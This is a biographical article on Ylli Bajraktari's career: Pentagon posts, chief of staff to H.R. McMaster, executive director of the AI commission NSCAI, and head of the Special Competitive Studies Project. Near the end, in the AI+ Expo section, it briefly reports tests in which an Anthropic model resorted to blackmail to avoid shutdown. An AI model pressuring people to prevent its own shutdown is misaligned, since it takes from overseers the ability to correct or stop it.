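# Ylli Bajraktari: from Pentagon policy staff to president of the Special Competitive Studies Project

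## From Kosovo to the Pentagon and the White House, up to 2018

Ylli Bajraktari is a Kosovo-born American national security official who heads the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a non-profit that studies US technology competition with China and other rivals. He previously ran the staff of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary body that Congress created in 2018. His career matters to US AI policy because both organisations set out to advise the US government on AI.

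Bajraktari came to the subject late, having been a Pentagon civil servant until 2018. He worked on Afghanistan and India, then managed the business of senior officials, the last of whom was H.R. McMaster, President Trump's second National Security Advisor.

### Kosovo, the 1999 war and the move to Washington

Bajraktari went to high school in the 1990s, when Kosovo was a province with an ethnic Albanian majority under repressive Serbian rule. In *A message for Kosova's Youth*, his May 2023 commencement speech at the American-affiliated college RIT Kosovo, he recalled spending his first year at the Sami Frashëri gymnasium, an academic high school, before the authorities expelled Albanian pupils. Kosovo's Albanian leaders chose peaceful resistance, and he walked to a makeshift high school for his remaining school years.

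Armed conflict between the Kosovo Liberation Army and Serbian forces followed. In 1999 NATO bombed Serbia for 78 days, until the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević withdrew his forces from Kosovo in June. The United Nations then ran the province for nearly a decade, and Kosovo declared independence in 2008, as ASU News' *Why the Kosovo-Serbia peace summit foundered* (2020) recounts.

Bajraktari says he entered government because of that intervention. In the 2023 speech he said he had wanted to "pay back the service" of the people who decided on the campaign and fought in it, and that meeting some of them in the Pentagon was the most gratifying part of the work. He gave the same reason in a sponsored interview, *Ylli Bajraktari Has a New Vision for U.S. Competitiveness*, where he called the NATO action "my first encounter with U.S. power used for good." Both accounts are his own and come decades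 after the event.

Sources differ on how he reached the United States. *Kosovo adviser becomes cause of clashes within the White House*, a Periskopi news article from the time he left the National Security Council, says he came as a war refugee. In *The powerful brothers Bajraktari of the White House*, the Macedonian columnist Ljupčo Popovski writes that the refugee was Ylli's younger brother, Ylber, who also became a Pentagon and White House official and later worked at SCSP. By this account, Ylber fled to Macedonia, guided a crew from the American network ABC there, and left for Washington on a refugee visa, while Ylli arrived separately. Earlier in the same column, however, Popovski says both brothers fled during the NATO campaign.

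Bajraktari's own words fit the second version better. He says he "moved" to the United States, and he told an audience in Kosovo that leaving is one of the most difficult decisions anyone makes, himself included. These remarks don't show what visa he held, so "immigrant", the word used in the sponsored interview, is the safer description.

He earned a bachelor's degree in international relations from George Washington University and a master's in public policy from Harvard, at the Kennedy School of Government according to Popovski. The degree subjects come from Potomac Officers Club's *Yll Bajraktari*, the fullest version of his official biography, which gives no year for either degree. It dates from his years at NSCAI and spells his first name "Yll", as many older documents do.

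His early work in Washington is better documented. The archive of the US Institute of Peace (USIP), which Congress founded to study how conflicts start and end, lists 13 titles under his name from 2005 to 2008, four of them with a colleague as lead author. Seven concern the former Yugoslavia, including briefings on the war crimes tribunal in The Hague, the divided city of Mitrovica and Kosovo's future security forces. Three more deal with the media in conflict zones, and the rest with Timor-Leste, the Afghan drug trade and the economic position of women in Iraq. None of the 13 is about computing or weapons. The last, from 2008, is a report on the relative success of the Afghan media.

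He also worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation that serves the Pentagon. That job appears only in the Potomac Officers Club biography, without dates. He may have held it between his last USIP report and his first government post.

### Joining the Defense Department

Sources differ on when Bajraktari entered government. He joined the Department of Defense in 2010, according to his current official biography, the Special Competitive Studies Project's *Ylli Bajraktari*, but Popovski writes that he and his brother entered public service in 2007.

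The earlier date is almost certainly Ylber's. *Presidential Fellows Program Develops Future DoD Leaders* (DVIDS, 2008), a Pentagon news story, reports that Ylber was in the 2006 class of a two-year federal program for graduates, then served in Baghdad on General David Petraeus's staff from February 2007 to February 2008. Ylli was still publishing with USIP in those years. He said in 2023 that he had spent "more than a decade" in government, which also fits a start in 2010.

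There is little evidence of what Bajraktari did in his first posts beyond his official biographies, which are copied from one another. The biography on the SCSP site matches the Wilson Center's *Yll Bajraktari*, from his time at NSCAI, almost word for word, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Bajraktari began in the office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the civilian staff that drafts the department's strategy and manages its dealings with foreign defense ministries. Country directors in that office handle relations with, or policy on, a single country. His first was Afghanistan, where the United States led a coalition and relied on other governments for part of the force. According to his Potomac Officers Club biography, his job was to persuade allies and partners to send more troops, both in talks with individual governments and in larger meetings. The biography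 gives no figures for the results.

He then became country director for India and worked to deepen cooperation on military technology. This is the first point in his career where technology appears. The biography describes the effort as successful but names no agreement or weapons project, so there is nothing specific to check.

Bajraktari then left the policy office to join the personal staff of General Martin Dempsey, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as a special assistant. The chairman is the highest-ranking US officer but does not command troops; he advises the president, the Secretary of Defense and the National Security Council. Bajraktari handled the policy side of Dempsey's preparation for that role.

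Bajraktari held all three posts within about four years, since his next chief, Robert Work, became Deputy Secretary of Defense in May 2014, according to *Smith-Turner Award*, a notice from the defense industry association NDIA. The deputy secretary is the department's second-ranking civilian and oversees much of its internal management. Bajraktari stayed with Work for about three years in what his biographies call "a variety of leadership roles". Press reports call him a special assistant. In a 2016 Medium profile of the brothers, which Conservative Review later quoted, he described the job as making sure the "visions" of the department's leaders were carried out.

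### The Third Offset Strategy

Work's best-known project was the Third Offset Strategy, the Pentagon's effort in the mid-2010s to keep a military lead over China and Russia through new technology. To "offset" an opponent is to use better weapons to make up for its numbers or its proximity to the battlefield. US planners counted two earlier offsets. In the 1950s the United States relied on nuclear weapons to balance the larger Soviet army, and from the 1970s it developed precision-guided weapons, stealth aircraft and better sensors. By the 2010s China and Russia had acquired much of the second set of technologies. Work looked for the next advantage in AI and autonomy, with machines that could sort information faster than human staffs and unmanned systems that could fight alongside soldiers.

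A Potomac Officers Club biography is the only source for the claim that Bajraktari was "instrumental in planning and executing" the strategy. Public credit at the time went to Work. In January 2017, Defense Secretary Ashton Carter gave Work the department's highest civilian honour, and the award citation named him as leading the Third Offset, according to Pellerin's *Work Receives Praise, DoD Distinguished Public Service Award*. A second account of the ceremony, *Pentagon Deputy to Stay on the Job During Transition* (2017), describes the strategy as one of the hardest management assignments Carter gave Work.

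Bajraktari probably played some part in the strategy, since he worked directly for the official in charge and his job was to see that official's plans through. But this is an inference from his position, and it does not show whether he shaped the strategy or mainly handled its paperwork and meetings. His current SCSP biography does not include the claim.

### Chief of staff to H.R. McMaster

On February 20, 2017, Trump named McMaster, an Army lieutenant general, as National Security Advisor, a week after firing Michael Flynn. The National Security Advisor is the president's chief White House aide on foreign and defense policy and directs the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates foreign, defense and intelligence policy across US agencies.

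Bajraktari stayed at the Pentagon after the 2016 election, then followed McMaster to the White House within months. Popovski writes that both brothers moved at the same time and that Ylber became the NSC's senior director for defense policy. If Ylli spent three full years with Work, his move would have come closer to late spring.

The biographies give Bajraktari's title there as Chief of Staff to the National Security Advisor, meaning that he ran the advisor's office. Periskopi calls him head of the NSC staff, but that was a separate job. Fortune reported that Trump made Keith Kellogg, a retired general, chief of staff of the whole council on the day he appointed McMaster.

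That office was still influential, because whoever runs it decides what the National Security Advisor reads and whom he sees. An official then serving in the administration told Conservative Review, a right-wing outlet whose article TheBlaze now hosts, that Bajraktari was a gatekeeper who reviewed every request before it reached McMaster's desk. Popovski, who admired him, wrote that nobody could reach McMaster without his permission. This is the best-attested part of his government career, since a hostile outlet and a friendly columnist gave the same description. According to his official biography, he also directed action "across the National Security Council" to prepare McMaster's advice to the president, but neither journalist describes him as having that wider authority.

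### The attacks of 2017

The Conservative Review article appeared in 2017, shortly after Sebastian Gorka, a Trump aide quoted in it, left the White House. It accused McMaster of quietly bringing senior Obama officials onto his staff while removing people Trump had hired, and presented the Bajraktari brothers as the main examples. It said that one brother had been assigned to promote the nuclear deal with Iran and that the other had become a trusted aide to Carter.

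Both of those descriptions fit Ylber, who, according to the article, had been Carter's deputy chief of staff and had worked on the Iran deal. The article's only criticisms of Ylli were that he had served under Work and controlled access to McMaster. It also said that the brothers' bosses lost their jobs because the Democrats had lost power. That was true of Carter, but Work stayed on under Trump until July 2017.

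Former colleagues had already defended him when reports about the brothers first spread on social media. Colin Kahl, former national security adviser to Vice President Joe Biden, called him a patriot who had served "in non-political DoD roles for years". Carl Woog, a former Obama official, said Bajraktari's story "is what makes America great", and Jacqueline Ramos of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, praised him as an honest and dedicated civil servant.

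All this came from the political circle that Conservative Review distrusted, so it was unlikely to persuade the outlet's readers. But Kahl's factual point holds up without his endorsement. Bajraktari kept his Pentagon job through a change of party, when political appointees normally leave, and he was still employed by the department when he left the White House. His presence on the NSC was not unusual, since about 90% of its employees under Obama were career professionals on loan from other agencies, according to CNN's *Bolton era begins with exits and anxiety at National Security Council*. None of this shows what he thought of Trump's policies, and the article gave no example of him obstructing one.

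In December 2017 McMaster met six foreign ministers from the Western Balkans, including Serbia's Ivica Dačić. Dačić later told a television interviewer that a man on McMaster's team had greeted him in fluent Serbian and introduced himself as Bajraktari from Kosovo. Dačić said it was now clear why America pursued the policy it did. Popovski, who retold the story, rejected the inference and argued that the brothers could not have risen so far without being fully committed to American interests. US support for Kosovo's statehood long predated Bajraktari's time in the White House.

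### Departure in April 2018

In March 2018 Trump congratulated Vladimir Putin on his re-election despite specific warnings from his advisers (Outside the Beltway, *Trump Congratulates Putin On 'Election' 'Win' Against Advice Of National Security Advisers*). Someone told the press about the warning, and online conspiracy theorists blamed Bajraktari. White House sources told Gabriel Sherman of *Vanity Fair* that nobody in the building believed he had leaked anything. Periskopi, which relayed Sherman's report, attributed the fixation on the Bajraktari brothers to their service under Obama and their Muslim family background.

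The same report gave two versions of how Bajraktari left. In one, John Bolton, whom Trump had chosen to replace McMaster, demanded the removal of Bajraktari and Michael Anton, the NSC's spokesman. John Kelly, the White House chief of staff, objected that both men were good officials, and Bolton replied that the president had authorised him to remove anyone he suspected of leaking. In the other version, from the sources who rejected the leak story, Bajraktari and Anton had already planned to leave when McMaster did.

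CNN's account supports the second version in Bajraktari's case. He left on McMaster's last day, along with Megan Badasch, the NSC's deputy executive secretary, and Fernando Cutz, another aide from McMaster's front office. Michigan Public's *Former national security adviser McMaster says he won't work for Trump again* (2024) dates that day to April 6, 2018, and Bolton took over on April 9. Anton's exit looks different, since CNN reported that he resigned after learning that Bolton planned to fire him. An adviser's closest aides often leave with him, and Bajraktari left before Bolton had the authority to dismiss anyone, though Bolton may well have wanted him gone too.

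### The medal and the National Defense University

The Pentagon gave Bajraktari its Distinguished Civilian Service Medal, the highest award for its career civilian employees. His biographies mention neither the year nor the reason. Officials said the medal recognizes careers of exceptional devotion and contributions of broad scope in policy, science, technical work or administration, according to *Work Honors Exceptional DoD Employees at Pentagon Ceremony* (Cronk, 2016). He is not among the seven recipients at that 2016 ceremony or the seven in *DoD David O. Cooke Excellence Awards Ceremony* (DVIDS, 2017). The Wilson Center biography includes the medal, so he had received it before he left NSCAI in 2021.

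After the White House, he became a Distinguished Visiting Research Fellow at the Institute for National Strategic Studies, part of the National Defense University, the Pentagon's graduate institution for officers and officials. He was on temporary assignment from the Office of the Secretary of Defense. According to his Potomac Officers Club biography, he planned and ran "the first Artificial Intelligence seminar for rising military and civilian leaders" while at the university. The biography gives no date or list of participants, and it is unclear whether "first" means first at the university or first anywhere in government.

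The seminar is the earliest work on AI in his record, apart from the claim about the Third Offset. Bajraktari has described his turn to AI as somewhat unexpected. He was asked to lead NSCAI, a major effort on what AI would mean for US national security, where Robert Work, his former chief at the Pentagon, was vice chair.

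## Executive director of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

Congress created NSCAI in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2019, which became law on August 13, 2018. Its task was to advise the president and Congress on how the United States should develop AI for national security and defense. It could recommend action but could not make rules. Congress gave it $10 million from the Pentagon's budget and required three reports. Leaders of six congressional committees appointed 12 of its 15 members, the Secretary of Defense appointed two, and the Secretary of Commerce appointed one. Judge Trevor McFadden (2019) explained these appointments in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, the first of two rulings on the commission's secrecy.

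Eric Schmidt chaired the commission, and Robert Work was vice chair. Schmidt had been Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011, then executive chairman of Google and later of its parent company, Alphabet, until 2017. The members included Oracle's chief executive, Safra Catz; Andy Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business; and senior AI managers from Microsoft and Google. The others included a university president, a former intelligence official and a former member of the Federal Communications Commission. The full list appears in *Complaint for Injunctive, Mandamus, and Declaratory Relief* (2019), which opened the lawsuit by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington non-profit that works on privacy and civil liberties.

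### Running the staff

The commission dates from 2018, but the earliest evidence of Bajraktari's work for it is from early 2019. The Washington Times (2019) reported on March 13, two days after the first meeting, that the commission had hired him as a staff member. It wrongly placed his time at the National Security Council under Obama and credited him with his brother's job under Ashton Carter. By April 22 he was asking Schmidt and Work for authority to approach Congress on the commission's behalf, so he was probably already in charge of the staff.

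The commissioners had other jobs. They met as a full group every other month and monthly in four working groups, which covered research, government use of AI, the workforce, and international competition and alliances. Bajraktari's staff worked full time. In July 2019 the staff numbered about 20, some hired directly and others on loan from the military services and government agencies. The *Staff List* in NSCAI's final report has 44 names besides the interns, 29 of them in research and analysis. It includes an Army lieutenant colonel, a Navy captain and an Air Force colonel. Some of the 44 may have left before the end, so the staff may never have been that large at one time.

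Bajraktari's one-page *Letter from the Executive Director*, in the final report, is mostly a note of thanks, including to the agencies that lent people to the commission. He wrote that the commission had consulted hundreds of representatives of companies, universities, civil society and government, as well as allies "from New Delhi to Tel Aviv to London." By his account, nearly all of the commission's partners agreed that AI is enormously powerful, that investment in it is urgent, and that democratic principles should guide its use. These points are broad enough that the agreement isn't surprising. The letter mentions no dispute among the commissioners and no decision of his own.

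According to emails that EPIC obtained through its lawsuit, Bajraktari told Schmidt and Work on August 2, 2019, that he had sent the commissioners a draft "beliefs document", which his staff had written as the foundation for a report due in November. Schmidt replied the next day with about a dozen comments. He disagreed that the United States was not leading in genomics, and he argued that the benefits of admitting foreign students far outweighed the risk that they would take knowledge home. He also wanted the document to cover semiconductors, and he thought the country needed a disaster plan in case it lost its overseas chip supply.

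In this exchange, which EPIC (2021) published, the staff wrote the first draft and the chair argued over its substance. Bajraktari praised the draft as balanced and collected the comments, but did not argue for a position of his own.

### Dealing with Congress

Bajraktari also built the commission's contacts on Capitol Hill. On April 24, 2019, he met an aide to Mitch McConnell, then the Senate majority leader. The aide, whom Bajraktari called "an old friend", offered to bring between 70 and 100 Senate policy staff to a one-hour briefing on AI. On May 6 Bajraktari met aides to McConnell and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader. They offered to host the session and introduce the commission to their House counterparts.

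Schumer had meanwhile sent Schmidt a draft bill to authorize $100 billion over five years for research in AI and nine other fields. When Schmidt asked for a written response to send back, Bajraktari offered to have one ready by the end of the next day. EPIC (2020) published these emails too.

One of his requests can be traced into law, though it concerned the commission's term rather than AI policy. On April 22, 2019, he asked Schmidt and Work to let him seek an extension from October 2020 to March 2021. He wrote that the commission had started only on March 11 and that the added months would give it time to explain its report to the administration that took office after the 2020 election. He wanted to act within weeks because the armed services committees were already drafting the annual defense bill. Both men agreed that morning.

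McFadden noted that the Senate's bill would have extended the commission through March 2021, the date Bajraktari had asked for. The final law set March 2021 as the deadline for the final report but let the commission continue until October, according to McFadden's second ruling, *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2020). Neither ruling identifies who wrote the clause, but the matching dates suggest that it began with Bajraktari's request.

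### The lawsuit over closed meetings

EPIC asked the commission in February 2019 to hold public hearings. By September the commission had held at least 13 meetings and received more than 100 briefings, all in private. It announced its full meetings only after they took place and published no agendas or minutes. On September 27 EPIC sued the commission, the Pentagon, and Schmidt and Bajraktari in their official capacities.

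The suit relied mainly on the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request existing records from a federal agency, and the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA). FACA requires bodies that advise the government to announce their meetings, open them to the public and publish their papers without waiting for a request. EPIC argued that the commission was more secretive than AI policymakers elsewhere, since Japan, Australia and the European Union had invited public comment on their plans. It also said the commission had not publicly mentioned any work on privacy.

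The government first argued that the commission was not an "agency" under FOIA, because it only gave advice and had no substantial authority. McFadden rejected this in December 2019. FOIA covers any "establishment in the executive branch", and Congress had described the commission in the same terms. The same act exempted another new body, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, from FOIA, so Congress knew how to write an exemption but had not written one for NSCAI.

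Government lawyers then used that defeat to argue that the commission, as an agency, could not also be an advisory committee. They also claimed that FACA did not apply because it exempts committees made up entirely of permanent staff, and the commission's members were permanent part-time federal employees. In June 2020 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against them on both points. FOIA's definition of an agency is broad enough to include bodies that cannot make binding decisions, so a purely advisory commission can fall under both FOIA and FACA. People who serve on a temporary commission are also temporary employees, not permanent ones. McFadden dismissed EPIC's claims under a third law, the Administrative Procedure Act, but found that EPIC was entitled to an order requiring the commission and its officers to open their meetings and publish their records.

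The commission began releasing records in January 2020 and had made 14 releases by the end of February 2021. The records included working group papers and an internal report on Chinese surveillance. They also showed that Schmidt's ethics disclosure form was 38 pages long, while such forms are usually no more than a dozen, according to EPIC (2021). Redactions made some of the records much less useful. In one email, Bajraktari reported an "extremely productive" conversation with University of Pennsylvania professors about research funding, but the public version omits all their recommendations.

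Bajraktari's part in the case seems to have been formal. The June 2020 ruling mentions him once, in a footnote that lists him and Schmidt as defendants, and contains no finding that he chose to close the meetings. EPIC's own history of the case does not list him as a defendant. But he managed the process that EPIC objected to. His August 2019 email shows that the draft beliefs document also went to the commission's expert advisers and volunteers, when the public had seen only a four-page report. The two sides settled in July 2021 (Bloomberg Law, *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved*, 2021).

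### From the interim reports to the final report

That four-page report had reached Congress on July 31, 2019, more than five months late. The delay is weak evidence of how the staff performed, because the deadline fell in February, a month before the commission first met. A fuller interim report followed in November. EPIC criticized it for a footnote attacking the European Union's main privacy law and for seeking greater "government access to data on Americans".

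In its final stage, the commission debated draft recommendations at public meetings in January and February 2021, then met publicly on March 1 to approve the report. The notice in the Federal Register (2021) listed Bajraktari among the opening speakers, ahead of Schmidt.

The commissioners warned that the United States could still defend itself without widespread use of AI but in the future would almost certainly lose without it. Their recommendations covered leadership, talent, hardware and innovation. Partnerships and the responsible use of AI ran through all four areas, according to *Blueprints for Action on AI*, CSET's announcement of a talk Bajraktari gave on the report at the Georgetown University research center in April 2021.

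The report also proposed safeguards for the government's use of AI. Agencies would assess the risks of their systems, an independent auditor would examine them, and a task force would consider legal restrictions. EPIC acknowledged these proposals but objected that the commission had not asked Congress for binding limits on AI or endorsed a ban on autonomous weapons.

### The recommendations he stressed

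A month after the report came out, Bajraktari set out his own priorities for the Pentagon in a Defense One article, *Four Things the Pentagon Needs to Do to Advance Its AI* (2021). The first was digital infrastructure. He wanted a common platform that would give staff across the department computing power and storage on demand, and let them share data and software under proper access controls. The Pentagon could build it by connecting existing projects, such as the Air Force's Platform One and a similar system at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which was then the Pentagon's AI office.

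His second priority was the workforce. The commission had proposed a US Digital Service Academy to train technical specialists for government. Bajraktari also wanted the military to identify members with a talent for computational thinking, create posts and certificates for them, and teach the basics of AI in initial training. He argued that troops would not fight differently until the military changed "the way they train and think".

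The remaining proposals dealt with how the department would adopt AI. Bajraktari wanted it in all major wargames and exercises, so that users could work with developers throughout a system's design. He also called for sustained pressure from senior leaders, including a steering committee of senior defense and intelligence officials to align strategy and spending. Citing the commissioners' experience, he wrote that at least half of adopting AI is organizational change. That emphasis fits his background as an aide to senior officials and may be why so little of the article concerns the technology itself. He gave no costs or order of priority for funding.

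In May 2021 he urged American technology companies to develop AI safely and responsibly. Thropp (2021), in *Yll Bajraktari of AI Commission Underscores Need for US Companies to Develop*, quoted him as saying that the technologies should "work with and toward democratic values". In the quoted remarks he named no practice that companies should give up, so he did not address EPIC's complaint about the lack of binding limits. That month he also told the podcast Eye on A.I. (2021) that Congress and the White House needed to act quickly to counter China's efforts in AI.

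### "AI-ready by 2025"

The final report called for the armed forces to be "AI-ready by 2025". Bajraktari's article, which ends with a call for an AI-ready force, suggests this meant a military with the shared computing systems, trained people and regular experiments it needed to use AI widely. A former defense secretary, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, called the target crucial and said that winning the competition with China and Russia would require real increases in defense spending of 3 to 5 percent a year.

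In *JAIC Chief*, Waterman (2021) reports that Lieutenant General Michael Groen, who headed the JAIC, identified culture and process as the biggest barriers. At a 2021 press conference, Work said that the United States had neither a strategy to win the AI competition nor the resources to carry one out, according to CSIS's *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager Needs to Be*.

The Pentagon then created a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office in 2022 and, in 2023, placed the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings in commercial technology, directly under the Secretary of Defense. The C4ISRNET opinion article *Pentagon must close technology gap, get AI right to win on battlefield* (August 2023) welcomed both changes but argued that small offices could not solve department-wide problems. CSIS, a Washington think tank, also found that the Pentagon had made a great deal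 of progress but was still well behind commercial industry.

The military probably missed the target. After Congress passed the defense act for fiscal 2026, the department issued a new AI strategy that signaled a move from experiments to large-scale operational use, according to Defense Opinion's *The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Challenge*. A military that was AI-ready in Bajraktari's sense would already have made much of that move. But new strategies tend to understate earlier progress, and by then the department had the dedicated AI leadership he had wanted.

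Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) report in *The NDAA* that the 2026 act also requires an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior Pentagon officials. The committee resembles the one Bajraktari called for five years earlier, but the resemblance alone does not show that his proposal led to it.

### The commission's last months

The extension had left the commission seven months between its final report and its closure. Bajraktari said the commission would spend the next six months working with the White House, Congress and the JAIC to carry out the main recommendations, according to Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report*. The commissioners would focus on getting specific proposals into the next defense authorization act.

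It is hard to count how many of the recommendations became law or policy, because the commission's ideas would have to be separated from those already moving through Congress. Schumer, for example, had drafted his research bill before the commission issued any report. The commission disbanded in October 2021, when its legal mandate expired.

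## Founding and leading the Special Competitive Studies Project since 2021

Eric Schmidt announced SCSP on October 5, 2021, four days after NSCAI closed. He wanted it to recommend how the United States could stay competitive as AI and other emerging technologies changed its security, economy and society. Schmidt became its chair and Bajraktari its chief executive, according to SCSP's *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021). Schmidt had also chaired NSCAI. In moving to SCSP, Bajraktari took on a wider subject and left government after about 11 years.

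### Who founded SCSP

Schmidt and Bajraktari met while Schmidt chaired the Defense Innovation Board, which advised the Pentagon on new technology, and Bajraktari worked for Robert Work. Schmidt later hired Bajraktari to run NSCAI and then its successor, according to *The Bridge Builder*, Northrop's (2022) profile of Schmidt for the news magazine The Wire China.

According to Northrop, SCSP was Schmidt's idea. As the commission wound down, he wanted to continue its work outside government, and he modeled SCSP on the Special Studies Project, which Nelson Rockefeller launched in 1956 with money from his family's foundation. Rockefeller recruited Henry Kissinger, then at Harvard, to direct the project, and its six panels studied national problems ranging from military strategy to foreign policy. SCSP also set up six panels, on foreign policy, intelligence, defense, the economy, society and future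 technology platforms, and it too relied on money from a family foundation.

Kissinger, who had just written a book about AI with Schmidt, said in the launch announcement that he was very pleased Schmidt had decided to lead the new project. He sounds more like a supporter of the project than someone who had asked for it, though he may have encouraged it in private.

Sources differ on whether Bajraktari was a founder. Schmidt said at the launch, "I am starting the SCSP", and SCSP describes itself on its website as his initiative. Yet Bajraktari's biography on the same site refers to him "launching SCSP". Winters (2022), in *Playing Both Sides*, an article for EPIC, wrote that Schmidt, Work and Bajraktari formed it together. Goldman (2025), in *Big AI isn’t just lobbying Washington—it’s joining it*, called Schmidt a "cofounder", which implies at least one other founder.

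"Founding chief executive" is the safest description of Bajraktari. Schmidt had the idea and supplied the money, and he said at the launch that Bajraktari was putting the team together. Bajraktari could also be called a co-founder if that term covers this kind of organising work.

### Money, board and staff

SCSP began as a private foundation, a kind of tax-exempt charity that usually gets its money from one person, family or company. Its parent was the Schmidt Innovation Fund, another private foundation, according to SCSP (2021). Winters calls the funder the Eric & Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, probably the same body. In *Witness Disclosure Requirement*, a May 2023 form for a House committee on China, Schmidt (2023) listed SCSP as a 501(c)(3) charitable organisation. That section of the tax code covers charities in general, so the two descriptions are compatible.

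The move out of government limited what outsiders could see, because the laws that EPIC had used against NSCAI do not apply to a private foundation. Winters called SCSP "a privatized version of the AI Commission". That description fits SCSP's leadership and much of its staff, but SCSP chooses its own subjects, whereas Congress had given NSCAI a mandate and deadlines.

Four former officials joined Schmidt on the board of advisors:

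- Robert Work, NSCAI's former vice chair.
- Michèle Flournoy, who under Obama had headed the Pentagon policy office where Bajraktari started.
- Nadia Schadlow, a former deputy national security advisor for strategy.
- Mac Thornberry, a former Republican congressman who had chaired the House Armed Services Committee and appointed Schmidt to NSCAI.

The board was bipartisan, but all four members came from the national security establishment, and two had either worked with Schmidt on the commission or appointed him to it. The board first met on October 26, 2021, when the staff presented draft research plans for each panel.

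Roughly a dozen people moved over from NSCAI, according to Northrop. They included much of its senior management. Michael Gable, the commission's chief of staff, became SCSP's executive vice president. Angela Ponmakha, NSCAI's director of operations and designated federal officer (the official who supervises an advisory committee on the government's behalf), became SCSP's chief of staff. Tara Rigler continued to run communications. SCSP had about 30 full-time employees in late 2023 and has since grown to about 50, slightly more than the commission's full staff list. Bajraktari's brother Ylber has also worked there as a vice president for policy focusing on defense and intelligence, according to SCSP's *Ylber Bajraktari*.

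### Reports and panels

SCSP published its first report, *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness*, on September 12, 2022. It was meant to do for technology competition as a whole what NSCAI had done for AI. According to the press release, which a user reposted on an American Economic Association forum, SCSP warned that the United States could lose its contest with China without dramatic action, and Schadlow called China the United States' "most capable technology peer".

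Work told reporters that day that 20 years of war in the Middle East had distracted the country while the rivalry over technology grew (George Washington University, 2022). In his view, NSCAI and SCSP existed to show that the competition was real, and the new report began to recommend how the government should organise itself to win. SCSP later issued another broad statement of its aims, the "Vision for Competitiveness".

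Much of its other work deals with single problems. In 2023 SCSP and the research organisation RAND ran wargames about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan to find out which commercial technologies could help defend the island. The same year SCSP published a memo on which federal authorities could govern AI, a report on generative AI, and a framework for deciding which uses of AI have the greatest consequences. Its staff wrote the framework with the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory.

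SCSP has since moved well beyond AI. Deep Tech Week's *Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP)*, an entry in an events directory, lists reports on the fusion energy supply chain, robotics, electric vehicles and China's challenge to American leadership in space. Another report, *The Digital Case Officer*, is about how AI could change espionage. SCSP also helped pay for a tracker of critical technologies at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank in Canberra.

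SCSP's defense work builds on what Bajraktari did at the Pentagon. In September 2025 it released *Offset X Evolved*, whose title recalls the Third Offset Strategy that he had worked on, or at least near, under Robert Work. SCSP's leaders argued that sensors, AI and autonomy would decide whether the US military could offset its adversaries' larger numbers. They wanted the Pentagon to create a Digital Command and a Digital Warfare Corps (Waterman, 2025, *Pentagon Needs a Digital Command*). This is a much harder request than the shared software platforms Bajraktari had asked for in 2021, because other parts of the military would have to give up staff, money and authority to the new command.

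### A proposal that became law

The proposal with the clearest path into law, Chuck Schumer's $100 billion research plan, predates SCSP. Schumer announced it in 2019 and said he had received input from Schmidt. Bajraktari had offered to prepare NSCAI's response to the plan.

*Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act*, a July 2023 investigation by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, traces the plan's path through Congress. Schumer and Representative Ro Khanna introduced it in 2020 as the Endless Frontier Act, which died in committee. They tried again in April 2021, a week after Schmidt and a group of former national security leaders urged President Biden to support it. The Senate then folded it into a larger bill on competition with China. In July 2022 Congress passed the result as the CHIPS and Science Act, with $52 billion for the American semiconductor industry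 and $10 billion authorised for regional technology hubs.

SCSP's first report came out less than two months later, so its published recommendations cannot have produced the law. People connected to SCSP did campaign for the bill. Flournoy signed a letter to congressional leaders with Schmidt in February 2022, and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who advised SCSP, spoke in favour of the bill on a panel. Bajraktari's 2019 offer shows that he was close to the bill at an early stage, but not that his staff's comments changed the text.

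On a call to promote an SCSP report in autumn 2022, Schmidt said of the CHIPS Act, "In practice, of course, it's just the beginning."

### Summits and the AI+ Expo

Events became as large a part of SCSP's work as reports. Its Global Emerging Technology Summit in September 2022 drew National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, and the deputy secretaries of defense and state. The guest list was remarkable for an organisation less than a year old, and it probably owed much to the contacts that Schmidt, Work and Bajraktari had made in government. Secretary of State Antony Blinken sent video remarks the following year.

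In 2024 SCSP began a series called "AI+", about how AI combines with other technologies. SCSP has held summits on robotics and, with a congressional commission, on biotechnology. The largest event in the series is the AI+ Expo in Washington, where technology companies meet officials who might buy from them.

Goldman, a reporter for Fortune, attended the Expo in June 2025. Senior military leaders discussed Ukraine's recent drone attacks on Russian air bases as an example of how AI was changing war. Procurement experts talked about how the Pentagon could buy technology faster. OpenAI promoted its o3 model, which was already running on a secure government supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The Washington AI Network organised a separate gala that week, sponsored by OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

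Goldman was struck by how little of the wider debate about AI came up at either event. She heard nothing about copyright, and no concern about tests in which an Anthropic model had resorted to blackmail to avoid a shutdown. Speakers talked mainly about beating China and about partnerships between companies and government. She wrote that the Expo presented Schmidt's worldview. Her account does not mention Bajraktari, who runs the organisation behind the Expo.

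### Schmidt's investments

Critics object that Schmidt has advised the government to spend more on AI while owning stakes in companies that could receive the money. The complaint began with NSCAI. When Northrop profiled him in June 2022, he still owned about $5.3 billion of stock in Alphabet, Google's parent company, and sat on the board of Rebellion Defense, which sells AI to the military. John Davisson, EPIC's director of litigation, told her that one person "who has a vested interest" should not control so much of federal AI policy.

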